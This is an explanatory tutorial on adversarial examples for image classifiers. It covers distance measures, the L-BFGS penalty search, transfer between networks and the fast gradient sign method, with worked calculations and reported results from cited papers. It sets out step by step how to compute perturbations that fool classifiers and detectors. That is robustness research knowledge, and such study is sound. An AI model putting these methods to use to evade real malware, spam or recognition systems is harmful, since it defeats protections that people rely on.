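# Generating adversarial examples: from the fast gradient sign method to the Carlini and Wagner attack

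## What is an adversarial example, and how is the search for one set up?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained model misclassify it. The best-studied cases are photographs. A neural network labels a picture correctly, an attacker shifts the brightness of its pixels by amounts a viewer would hardly notice, and the network then gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers first reported such images for deep networks in 2013 and developed a family of methods for computing them over the next four years. The idea also applies to spam, malware and graphs, where the attacker adds or deletes edges. The attacker's change to the input is called the perturbation, written δ (delta).

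One reason to study adversarial examples is security, since somebody may profit from slipping a malicious file past a malware detector. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add that adversarial search can expose rare failures. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an adversary may find one quickly. They also see adversarial examples as a measure of how far machine vision still is from human vision. Networks rival people on ordinary test images, but small perturbations can reduce a network's accuracy to the level of guessing.

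### The classifier and its input gradient

An image classifier is a function that takes a vector x of numbers representing an image. A grey-scale picture has one entry per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour picture has three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue. A neural network classifier passes x through a series of layers, each of which typically multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights and constants. The network produces one score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the logits as Z(x). The predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

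A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For class i,

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all classes. The results are positive, add up to 1 and keep the order of the logits. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability where it was.

Training also needs a number for how wrong the network is on an image, and for classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss. If the correct class y is class i, the loss is

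J(x, y) = −log pᵢ = log Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ) − Zᵢ.

It is close to 0 when the correct class has nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks.

Training lowers the loss using the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Backpropagation computes these derivatives in one backward pass, starting at the loss and applying the chain rule layer by layer, multiplying by each layer's own derivative. An attacker holds the weights fixed and continues the pass back to the pixels to get the input gradient, ∇ₓJ(x, y), a vector with one entry per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. As Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, ordinary backpropagation supplies this derivative.

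A classifier with four inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Its score is f(x) = w·x + b, with w = (2, −1, 1, −2) and b = −0.2. The class is A if f is positive and B otherwise, and the logits are (f, 0). Take the input x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4), whose correct class is A. Then

f = 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.4,

so the classifier is right, though by a modest margin. Softmax gives A a probability of 0.599 and B 0.401, and the cross-entropy loss is −log 0.599 = 0.513. At the boundary between the classes f would be 0, both probabilities would be one half, and the loss would be log 2, or 0.693.

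Because f is linear, its gradient with respect to x is w at every point. For the loss, the chain rule multiplies w by the probability of A minus 1, which is −0.401. This gives an input gradient of (−0.803, 0.401, −0.401, 0.803). Raising the first input raises the probability of A and lowers the loss. Raising the fourth does the opposite. In a deep network, the gradient of f changes with x, so the same calculation holds only near the point where it is made.

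Experiments mostly use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits in ten classes. Each image is greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a vector of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of ten kinds of object, such as cats, ships and lorries. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels in colour, which takes three numbers per pixel, or 3,072 in total. ImageNet, in the version that most classifiers train on, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. These photographs are much larger, and one at 299 by 299 pixels is a vector of 268,203 numbers.

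### Three ways to measure a change

To measure how slight a change is, most of the literature uses one of three distances between the original image x and the altered image x + δ. The L0 distance is the number of input values that differ. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single input value.

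They can disagree completely about which of several changes is the smallest. If an attacker changes s inputs by the same amount a, up or down, the distances are s, a√s and a. Here are three ways of altering one MNIST digit:

| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 1.0, from black to white | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 pixels by 0.05 each | 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| All 784 pixels by 0.03 each | 784 | 0.84 | 0.03 |

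The single flipped pixel is the smallest change under L0, the middle row is the smallest under L2, and the faint shift of the whole picture is the smallest under L-infinity. An attacker's choice of distance therefore determines what the result looks like, with L0 producing a few conspicuous dots and L-infinity a weak haze. For colour pictures, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once under L0 if any of its three colour values changes, while others count each changed value separately.

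None of the three distances matches human perception exactly. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, showed that two images can look much the same despite a large distance between them. Slightly rotating or shifting a 32 by 32 photograph barely changes how it looks, but in their two examples at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and some value moved by at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. They also showed that a small distance can change what people see. A member of the team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand, altering 4.48% of the pixels on average, and people then named the original digit only 3% of the time. When an automatic attack altered slightly more pixels, 4.90%, people still named the original digit 97% of the time.

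L2 belongs to a family of norms that raise each change to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root, but no choice of p fully accounts for what people notice. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested the family in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* Participants strengthened a change step by step until they could just see it, and the analysis kept the 42 who had paid attention throughout. On a picture of a cat, one change touched 288 red values scattered at random and another touched 288 red values around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at a strength of 62 brightness steps out of 255 and the one around the eyes at 37. Every norm in the family depends only on how many values change and by how much, so under any of them the two changes should become visible at the same strength.

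Limits on the size of a change are often written as fractions of 255 because image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A common L-infinity limit is 8/255, about 0.031. People can usually detect changes of this size, although they are often called imperceptible. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been attacked. They almost always missed changes of 1/255, but at 8/255 their success rate passed 80%. Changes of 1/255 were still enough to cut a standard, undefended network's accuracy on the same collection of birds from 73.7% to 0.15%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 39.2% at 1/255 and to 6.5% at 2/255.

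Changes made under the same limit can differ in how visible they are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten participants each looked at 40 adversarial images from four attacks, all with a limit of 16/255, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Current work describes such changes more carefully. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) still uses 8/255 but describes the result as small and "not strictly imperceptible".

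Carlini and colleagues concede that pixel distances match real threats poorly, but defend them as precise, arguing that a model that fails within a small pixel distance will almost certainly also fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions. This argument is sound for models that fail, but it doesn't show that a model that passes is safe. Sharif and colleagues point out that defences built for these distances break down when the attacker merely rotates the picture.

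### The two forms of the search

An attacker wants the model to err and wants the perturbation to stay small, and these aims pull against each other. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a large comparison of attacks, divide the methods into two families by how they settle the conflict. A fixed-budget attack sets a limit ε (epsilon) on the perturbation and does as much damage as it can within it:

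maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0, 1]ⁿ.

Here ‖δ‖ stands for whichever distance the attacker has chosen, and n is the number of inputs. A minimum-norm attack leaves the size open and looks for the smallest perturbation that works:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model misclassifying x + δ, and x + δ in [0, 1]ⁿ.

The last condition, the box constraint, is the same in both. Pixel values must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so a pixel at 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02, even if ε allows more.

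The attacker wants to change the predicted class, but the fixed-budget problem maximises a loss instead because a tiny step in x almost never changes the class. The derivative of the class is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. The loss does respond to tiny steps, so it can guide the search, but it can rise a good deal without the class changing, and the attack succeeds only when the class changes. In the minimum-norm problem, the constraint depends on the class, which creates the same difficulty, and attacks of this kind differ largely in how they handle it.

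Results from a search for the smallest perturbation convert easily into fixed-budget results. Once an attacker has found a working perturbation for each image, the success rate at any budget ε is the share of images whose perturbation is no larger than ε, and the median perturbation size is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images. A fixed-budget run gives the success rate only at the ε the attacker chose. Both problems have exact solutions in principle, but Carlini and colleagues stress that finding them for a deep network usually takes too much computation, so practical attacks approximate them.

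### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class t, and in the fixed-budget form it minimises J(x + δ, t) instead of maximising J(x + δ, y). Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the difference with face recognition, where one person wants to avoid recognition and another wants to be taken for a particular authorised user. Targeted attacks are harder. On ImageNet they can also be more informative, because an untargeted attack may only swap a Siberian husky for an Alaskan malamute, which does little harm. A targeted attack can be turned into an untargeted one by trying every wrong class and keeping the result closest to x. With only two classes, as in the four-input classifier, the two kinds of attack coincide because there is only one wrong class.

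Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights and may only be able to submit images and see the probabilities or just the predicted class. Outsiders seldom have the weights of a commercial system, but Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attack at a given ε also withstands every black-box attack at that ε, but the reverse does not hold. Keeping the weights secret is also weak protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model, attack that, and rely on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made for one model is also misclassified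 by another.

### What success and failure prove

For any image, model and distance measure, there is a smallest perturbation that causes misclassification. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) define its size as the minimum adversarial distortion, which is the natural measure of how robust the model is at that image. An adversarial example at distance 0.8 proves that the minimum is at most 0.8. This upper bound holds however the attacker found the example, but it does not rule out another example at 0.1. A lower bound means that no perturbation below a certain size causes misclassification. Because this claim covers every possible image within that distance, only a proof can establish it.

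A failed attack establishes neither bound. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) explains that an attack fails either because there is no adversarial example within reach or because the attack is too weak to find one. The failure alone doesn't show which is the case.

When an attack on a defended model fails, the history of proposed defences suggests that the attack may have been too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen of the defences they examined. These came from leading conferences, and their inventors had already tested them with attacks designed to break them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports a more recent case, using a defended model for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. A standard set of attacks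 succeeded on at most 52% of images, while an attack tailored to the defence succeeded on more than 85%. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on a model's true robustness, and a better attack might lower it.

Some work estimates the lower bound without proving it. Weng and colleagues proposed a score called CLEVER, which samples gradients around an image and uses them to estimate how fast the logits could change. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample, in which a rounding step is added in front of a fragile network and rounds each pixel value up to the next of a fixed set of levels. The network is about as easy to fool as before, but its output now changes in tiny steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the score comes out as if nothing could fool the network. This is called gradient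 masking, which means that the gradients have become useless to an attacker although the adversarial examples still exist.

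## How were adversarial examples first found in deep networks?

The first studies of the problem concerned spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer who incurs a penalty for every change to a message. The spammer looks for the altered message with the lowest total penalty that the filter lets through, which makes this a minimum-norm attack on words instead of pixels. The team tested the attack on a naive Bayes filter, which adds up a score for each word, using 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of the original spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481. A second filter, designed to account for the added words, missed 93.

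Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows everything about the filter. Their attacker can only submit messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They proved that, for linear filters that check whether each word is present, a manageable number of queries is enough to find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

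These attacks worked on linear classifiers, and some researchers hoped that non-linear ones would hold up better. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes a 2013 non-linear detector of malicious PDF files. The most aggressive attack its inventors tried got only 0.025% of malicious files past it, which they credited to its non-linearity. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple for this one.

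Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), from the same group, described a stronger, gradient-based attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. It starts from a score g(x) that is positive for malicious inputs and tries to minimize it within a fixed distance of the original input. The attack takes a short step against the gradient of g, moves the result back within the distance limit if necessary, and repeats until the score stops falling. In a demonstration on MNIST, it turned a 3 into an image that a linear classifier labelled 7, although the image only weakly resembled a 7.

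The main test used PDF files, which the detectors classified from the counts of about 100 keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't easily remove them without corrupting the file. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a file past a linear detector. These attacks already transferred between models, since an attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on only 100 files.

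Neural networks seemed much more robust only because g was almost flat over large regions, so gradient descent made little progress. Adding a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate files made many more attacks succeed. This was an early case of gradient masking, since the evasions already existed but the gradient of g alone had not led the attack to them.

### What was new in 2013

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the same weakness in deep networks trained on photographs and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They presented the paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2014. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team was trying to understand what networks learn, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected the change to appear in the background or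 the object's shape, but could hardly see it.

Szegedy and colleagues found that networks that do well on new photographs often misclassify images almost identical to ones they classify correctly, contrary to a common assumption. They also found that the same altered image can fool a second network with a different design or different training data. Earlier work on PDF files had already used gradient attacks and transfer through a substitute model. The new findings were how little a photograph had to change and how widely the problem occurred.

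### The search for the closest image

The exact targeted minimum-norm problem is to find the valid image closest to x in L2 distance that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class t. The condition on the class makes this hard, because the images a deep network classifies as t can form a region of almost any shape, and a local search can settle on a point that is not the closest. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, point out that the untargeted problem is awkward even for a linear classifier. The correct class occupies a region with flat sides, and an adversarial image can lie beyond any of them, so the acceptable images surround the region instead of forming one convex set.

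Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the class with a penalty:

minimise c‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ in [0, 1]ⁿ.

The loss J is small when the network gives class t a high probability. The positive constant c sets how much weight distance has relative to J in the search.

For each value of c, they ran an optimiser called box-constrained L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno). Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Newton's method chooses better steps by also using the curvature, meaning how the slope changes in every direction, but it needs a table of n² second derivatives for an image with n pixels, or 614,656 for one MNIST digit. L-BFGS avoids this table by estimating the curvature from the last few steps and the change in the gradient over each. The box constraint keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

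### Which value of c gives the closest example?

The penalty form doesn't guarantee that the network will classify the result as t, so the attacker has to try several values of c. Szegedy and colleagues describe a line search for the minimum c that succeeds. The search should be for the maximum, because c multiplies the distance and a larger c makes the perturbation smaller.

To check this, take two values c₁ < c₂ and suppose that the optimiser finds the true minimum for each, with perturbations δ₁ and δ₂ and losses J₁ and J₂. Since each perturbation is the best for its own c,

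c₁‖δ₁‖ + J₁ ≤ c₁‖δ₂‖ + J₂ and c₂‖δ₂‖ + J₂ ≤ c₂‖δ₁‖ + J₁.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the losses gives (c₂ − c₁)‖δ₂‖ ≤ (c₂ − c₁)‖δ₁‖, so ‖δ₂‖ ≤ ‖δ₁‖. The largest c that still produces an adversarial example therefore produces the closest one.

The four-input classifier from the previous section shows the effect. It gives x the score f = 0.4 and the class A, and the attacker wants B, which requires a score of zero or below. The best direction is straight against w, whose length is √10, and the penalty problem then has an exact solution for each c:

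| c | Length of δ | New score f | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.655 | −1.67 | B |
| 1.0 | 0.370 | −0.77 | B |
| 1.5 | 0.159 | −0.10 | B |
| 1.7 | 0.079 | 0.15 | A |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.40 | A |

The attack stops working at c = √10/2, or about 1.58. At that value, δ has length 0.4/√10, or about 0.126, which is exactly the distance from x to the boundary. An attacker who took "minimum c" literally would lower c towards zero and get ever larger perturbations.

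The phrase makes sense if the constant multiplies the loss instead of the distance. Dividing the objective by c leaves the best δ unchanged and gives ‖δ‖ + (1/c)J, so the largest c on the distance corresponds to the smallest constant on the loss. Tabacof and Valle put their constant on the loss and look for the lowest one that works, as do Carlini and Wagner in their attack. Wiyatno and colleagues still mix up the two versions, keeping c on the distance but describing raising it until an adversarial example appears, even though raising it makes success less likely.

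Szegedy and colleagues note that the penalty method gives the exact answer when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. Neural networks are not convex, so the optimiser may miss the true minimum for a given c, and the distance it finds is only an upper bound on the smallest distance.

### How small were the changes?

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per input value, which is the L2 distance divided by √n. On AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. AlexNet classified every altered picture in the paper's randomly chosen examples as an ostrich. Similarly faint changes also stopped a car detector from recognising cars. The detector was built on a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from unlabelled YouTube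 images. For every network and image the team tried, the search found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

The team made a more systematic comparison on MNIST, attacking six classifiers and recording the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to 0%. This was 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers, although both misclassified fewer than 2% of ordinary test digits. It was 0.062 for a linear classifier with no hidden layers, so a classifier did not need depth to be vulnerable. A strong penalty on large weights raised the figure for a linear classifier to 0.14, but also raised its error on ordinary test digits to 20%.

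The 0% accuracy is guaranteed, because the search continues until each image is misclassified. The important finding is that such a small distortion is enough. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times the distortion of the adversarial digits, made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

### Did the examples fool other networks?

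To check whether the perturbations worked only on the network they were made for, Szegedy and colleagues tested each of six classifiers on the digits altered to fool the other five. Examples made for the larger of the two deep networks fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, while noise of size 0.1, larger than the perturbations, caused no errors on it. Examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. Of the examples made for other classifiers, those made for the heavily penalised linear one fooled the smaller deep network most often, at 48.1%. Their perturbations were also larger, at 0.14, but noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of only 5% on that network.

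All these classifiers had been trained on the same digits, which might have explained their shared mistakes. To test this, the team split the 60,000 training images in half. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. Each network misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test digits. The team then altered test digits to fool one network and tested all three networks on them.

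| Digits shown | Size of change | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, amplified | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, amplified | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, amplified | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
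| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the adversarial examples made for network A raised network C's error to only 5.9%. When the perturbations were amplified to 0.1 in the same direction, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. A minimum-norm attack stops as soon as it crosses the first network's decision boundary, so a second network with a slightly different boundary will often still classify the example correctly. The amplified results are therefore much stronger evidence that the networks share a weakness.

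The paper describes amplifying the perturbation from 0.06 to 0.1 as a 40% increase, but the increase is 67%. The printed formula is also wrong, because it rescales the perturbation to a total L2 length of 0.1, which would shrink it to about a seventeenth of its size. The reported sizes make sense only if 0.1 is the root-mean-square change.

### How much can each layer stretch a change?

Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a small change in its input, to see where the instability might come from. If a layer never turns a change of length d into one longer than L·d, then L is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, L is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. The usual non-linear step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can't lengthen a change.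 Multiplying the bounds for all the layers gives a bound for the whole network.

AlexNet's five convolutional layers could amplify a change in their input by at most 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 times, and its three fully connected layers by at most 3.12, 4 and 4 times. The product of these bounds is about 793,000.

A large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, because the layers may stretch different directions. For example, if one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10, each layer has a bound of 10. The product of the bounds is 100, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged.

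A small bound, however, guarantees that perturbations below a certain size can't change the classification. The four-input classifier's single linear layer can stretch a change by at most √10, so no perturbation shorter than 0.4/√10 = 0.126 can move its score from 0.4 to zero. In a deep network, the product of the layers' bounds is usually far too large for such a guarantee to be useful. If AlexNet's top logit led the next by 10, a bound of 793,000 would guarantee only that perturbations shorter than about 0.000009 can't change the prediction.

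Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that the bounds did not explain transfer, and suggested penalising large bounds during training. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, written for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, raises the further objection that a Lipschitz constant measures the greatest stretch anywhere in the input space, while an adversarial example depends on how the network behaves near one image.

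### Rare but everywhere

Szegedy and colleagues also tried to explain how networks could do so well on test images if nearly every image has an adversarial example close to it. They guessed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that are extremely improbable but dense, like the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the real line is almost certain to be irrational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, a test set might never contain an adversarial example even though each of its images had one close by.

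This would explain why random noise did so little harm, but the analogy with rational numbers can't be exact. A network's logits change continuously with the image, so if a wrong class has strictly the highest logit at one point, it also has the highest logit at every point close enough to it. Each pocket therefore has some volume, unlike a single rational number. The team said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur. Tabacof and Valle later tested how isolated the pockets are.

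### The cost of the search

Szegedy and colleagues also tried mixing a pool of adversarial examples into the training data, constantly replacing some with new ones. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using a penalty on large weights and about 1.3% using dropout, which switches off random units during training. They saw a gain only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. They measured accuracy on ordinary digits, so the result doesn't show whether the network had become harder to attack.

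The experiment was hard to extend because each adversarial example needed its own search. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wrote that the computation these searches required had made adversarial training impractical. *DeepFool* (2015), a later minimum-norm attack, is much faster.

The procedure Tabacof and Valle describe shows why the search is slow. They multiply the loss by a tiny constant and double that constant until the attack succeeds. They then repeatedly halve the interval between a value that fails and one that works. Each value requires a new run of L-BFGS with up to 150 iterations, and each iteration needs at least one forward and backward pass through the network. With 20 values, one image can take 3,000 iterations, and one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training digits can take 180 million. The weights keep changing during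 training, so the examples soon go out of date and the search has to be repeated.

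## How can a single gradient step fool a network?

In December 2014, a year after the first adversarial photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the long search with a calculation that needs only one gradient. Their fast gradient sign method is a fixed-budget attack, in which the attacker picks ε and changes every pixel by that amount. The calculation only has to determine whether to raise or lower each pixel.

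"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" measures the change to an image by L-infinity distance because an 8-bit image file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. The paper argues that a classifier therefore has no good reason to change its answer when every pixel changes by less than that.

### Deriving the step

Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y). Close to x, the loss is approximately a linear function of the perturbation:

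J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·δ = J(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ.

The attacker wants the largest possible sum, with every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Because the L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can maximise each term on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term equals ε|gᵢ|, and no permitted δᵢ gives more. The solution is

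δ = ε·sign(g), so x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)),

and the estimated rise in the loss is ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. A pixel with little effect on the loss moves as far as a pixel with a large effect, because moving it that far adds nothing to the L-infinity distance.

The attack takes one forward and one backward pass, while the L-BFGS search could take thousands. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) removes the backward pass by using a linear formula to predict the gradient from the values in one of the network's hidden layers.

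A targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen class t, which reverses the sign:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took t to be either a random class or the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. They also tested a version for L2 distance:

x′ = x + ε·g/‖g‖₂.

Here the pixels share a single budget, and g·δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as g. Pixels with more effect on the loss therefore change more. The estimated rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₂.

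### The attack on four inputs

The four-input classifier from the first section gives x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4) a score of 0.4 and the correct class, A. Its input gradient is (−0.803, 0.401, −0.401, 0.803), with signs (−1, 1, −1, 1). With ε = 0.07, the step leads to (0.53, 0.37, 0.43, 0.47), where

f = 1.06 − 0.37 + 0.43 − 0.94 − 0.2 = −0.02,

and the class changes to B. Each input lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of its weight. These absolute values sum to 6, so the attack works as soon as ε exceeds 0.4/6, or 0.067. No perturbation with a smaller L-infinity distance can succeed, because no other choice of signs lowers the score faster.

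The L2 step reaches the boundary with the perturbation (−0.08, 0.04, −0.04, 0.08). This is shorter than the sign step that reaches the boundary (0.126 versus 0.133), but its largest single change is bigger (0.08 versus 0.067). The L2 step is therefore the best one only under L2 distance, and the sign step only under L∞ distance, which measures the largest single change.

Even here, the linear estimate of the loss is slightly wrong. It predicts a loss of 0.682 after the step with ε = 0.07, and the true value is 0.703. The method is still exact for a linear classifier with two classes, because the loss rises whenever the score falls, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. With more classes, even a linear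 classifier has several competing scores, and one perturbation usually can't be the best against all of them.

### Why the number of inputs matters

The same sum explains how a faint change can have a large effect. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, the sign step moves it by ε·m·n. For the four-input classifier this is 0.07 × 1.5 × 4 = 0.42. Adding pixels doesn't increase the L-infinity distance, but it does add terms to the sum. The table shows how far the score moves when ε and every weight have size 0.01:

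| Picture | Inputs | Directions chosen at random | Directions chosen from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.0028 | 0.078 |
| 299 by 299 colour photograph | 268,203 | 0.052 | 26.8 |

The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so their typical total grows only with √n. When the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, all the effects add up. This makes the attack 28 times as strong as random noise of the same size on the digit, and 518 times as strong on the photograph.

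The figure of 26.8 is unrealistic because it assumes that weights stay the same size as pictures grow. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that typical weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Engineers set the starting weights this way to keep the scores from growing with the number of inputs. The effect of the attack then grows with √n instead of n. If the digit classifier's weights average 0.01, the photograph classifier's would average about 0.00054, and its score would move by 1.45. This is still 18.5 times as far as the digit classifier's score moves, compared with 342 times in the original argument.

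Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n rule for many designs of untrained networks, then tested whether it still holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained similar networks on each size. The sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries grew in proportion to √n, and the networks became easier to fool, though their accuracy on pictures without adversarial changes stayed the same. Copying pixels adds no information, so the growing vulnerability came from the classifiers, not the pictures. Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on size.

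### When the step misses

In a deep network the gradient at x describes the loss only near x, and a step of size ε may go too far. Adding one hidden unit to the four-input classifier is enough to show this:

F(x) = f(x) + 10·max(0, x₄ − 0.45).

At x the fourth input is 0.4, so the new unit outputs zero and the gradient is the same as before. The sign step still raises x₄. Once x₄ passes 0.45, the new unit raises the score faster than the other changes lower it. Along the direction of the step, the score falls from 0.4 to 0.1 at ε = 0.05 and then rises again, so the attack fails at every ε. Yet the point (0.52, 0.38, 0.42, 0.45), which is within 0.08 of x, is an adversarial example with a score of −0.02. An attacker who recomputed the gradient along the way could find it.

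For this reason, the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) strongly discourage using the method for attack or defence. The method does work on many deep networks, though, and *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition under which a single step must work. For a step along the gradient itself, as in the L2 version, the relative error in the linear estimate of the score's change is at most the largest relative change in the gradient within the step's length. If the gradient changes by at most 10%, for example, the step achieves at least 90% of the estimated change.

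They proved that the gradient changes this little in most two-layer networks with random weights, if the network has many inputs and isn't extremely wide. One step then very probably reverses the sign of the score, and its length is only about 1/√n of the input's length, up to a constant factor. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, extended the result to networks of any large width and to more layers. Networks have random weights before training, so neither proof covers the trained networks that people attack.

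### The first error rates

Goodfellow and colleagues tested trained networks. Two of the networks used maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several linear functions. The last column shows the average probability that the network gave to its wrong answers.

| Images | Network | ε | Error | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax classifier with no hidden layers | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
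| MNIST | Maxout | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The maxout network misclassified only about 1% of unaltered digits. The team took the success of such a simple attack as evidence that deep networks behave much like linear ones, but later researchers have disputed this explanation.

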